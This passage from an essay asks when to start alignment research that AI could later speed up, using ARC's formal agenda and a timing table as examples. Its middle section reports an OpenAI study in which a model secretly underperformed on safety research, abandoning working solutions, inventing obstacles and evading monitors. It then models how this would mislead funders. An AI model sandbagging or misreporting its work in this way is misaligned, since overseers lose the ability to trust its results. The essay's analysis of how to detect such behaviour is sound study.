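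Christiano has long opposed waiting. In a 2016 essay, reprinted in *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026), he argued that developers might reach very capable AI without any new ideas about intelligence, and that building it wouldn't necessarily teach them how to align it. In August he said his guess in the essay about what such AI would look like described 2026 well, so he doubts that waiting for more information would have helped much.

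His argument now is mainly about conditions during the wait. If current methods break down, he expects people to gain months or years, not decades, and thinks even a four-year delay is less likely than not. Scarce human attention would go to immediate threats. AI systems might still produce poor conceptual work that looks good in the short term, and people might not understand an AI's new idea quickly enough to rely on it.

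Christiano claims that people's preparation will still matter when AIs can help, not that people should do the work alone. ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its research as possible, and Patel writes in his summary of the November interview that the hope is for AIs to work out how to align superintelligence while AI research is accelerating.

### What the proofs do not supply

Much of ARC's agenda lacks the kind of exact statement that the Unique Games Conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis have. "Mechanistic" has no formal definition, and nobody has turned the last row of the table into a conjecture that an AI could try to prove. A proof checker also can't determine whether a theorem would make an AI safe.

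*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), by Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medalists, makes a related distinction. It accepts that AI can now solve major problems, but argues that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. ARC is a partial exception, because a correct algorithm for estimating risk would be useful even if nobody understood the explanations it used. But people would have to understand what the estimate means and what it leaves out before relying on it to release a model.

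Still, Moshkovitz's comment suggests that AI can invent new ideas, not just fill in details, when the goal is clear. It may also learn to propose good definitions, which people would then have to judge.

Anyone planning to hand alignment research to AI also needs to know that the AI is working as well as it can. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without disclosing it. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when they were framed as safety research and about 16% when they were framed as capabilities research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

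The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts, and a model might reasonably refuse some of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitors. The result may therefore not apply to ARC's mathematics. But OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behavior, which grew during training for reasons OpenAI couldn't fully identify.

False evidence about a program could do more harm than the lost work. In the earlier example, a missed milestone lowered a program's chance of being viable from 20% to 10%. If an AI did the work and its success rates fell in the same proportion as GPT-6 Astra's, viable programs would succeed 37.5% of the time instead of 60%, and others about 6% instead of 10%. A miss should then lower the chance of viability only to about 14%. A funder who didn't know the AI was holding back would be too quick to end the program.

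Formal proofs offer some protection, because a proof that passes the checker is correct whatever the AI's motives. ARC can therefore trust the theorems an AI proves more than its claims that it can't prove a theorem. ARC could also pose many of its problems as pure mathematics, without mentioning safety, and compare the results with those it gets when safety is mentioned.

### Which parts AI makes cheaper

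AI should make it much easier to solve problems that have exact statements and answers a computer can check. Winer describes building estimators for new types of network as extremely parallelizable, and suggests giving different types to different academics. AI agents could take many of them instead, as well as write code for experiments and search for counterexamples or a proof that ARC's goal is impossible. ARIA redirected its program partly because better AI makes this type of work more productive.

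AI helps much less with deciding what to prove, agreeing on which behavior counts as catastrophic, or persuading a developer to delay a release because of an estimate that nobody can interpret. Some of these tasks need people because they concern what people want, and others need time for trust to develop.

Suppose the eight-year theory consists of five years of work that AI will do five times as fast from year 2, and three years of work that it won't speed up. The best time to start depends on which part comes first. The last column assumes that the deadline has a 10% chance of arriving each year.

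| Plan | Finishes after | Chance of finishing before the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wait two years, then do everything | 6 years | 53% |
| Start now on the part AI will speed up | 5.6 years | 55% |
| Start now on the part AI won't speed up | 4 years | 66% |

Starting now saves two years if people work on the right part of the problem, but less than five months otherwise. Theorists who spend 2027 proving lemmas may therefore gain very little over a team that waits, while those who work out precisely what a safety estimate should measure could gain a lot.

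In practice the parts depend on each other. Winer says progress on ARC's technical problems has made its larger aims clearer, which has led to more technical progress. People may have to prove some theorems that AI could soon prove faster, because that is how they discover that a definition is wrong.

AI can also speed up a moonshot's first test. If agents can try thousands of possible explanations on tiny trained networks, ARC may learn much sooner whether finding explanations takes far more compute than training. That is a good reason to run the test now, even for someone who would leave most of the remaining work to AI. The team of five could test its own theory the same way, by giving AI agents the question the theory is most likely to fail on and a checker that doesn't depend on the agents' own reports.
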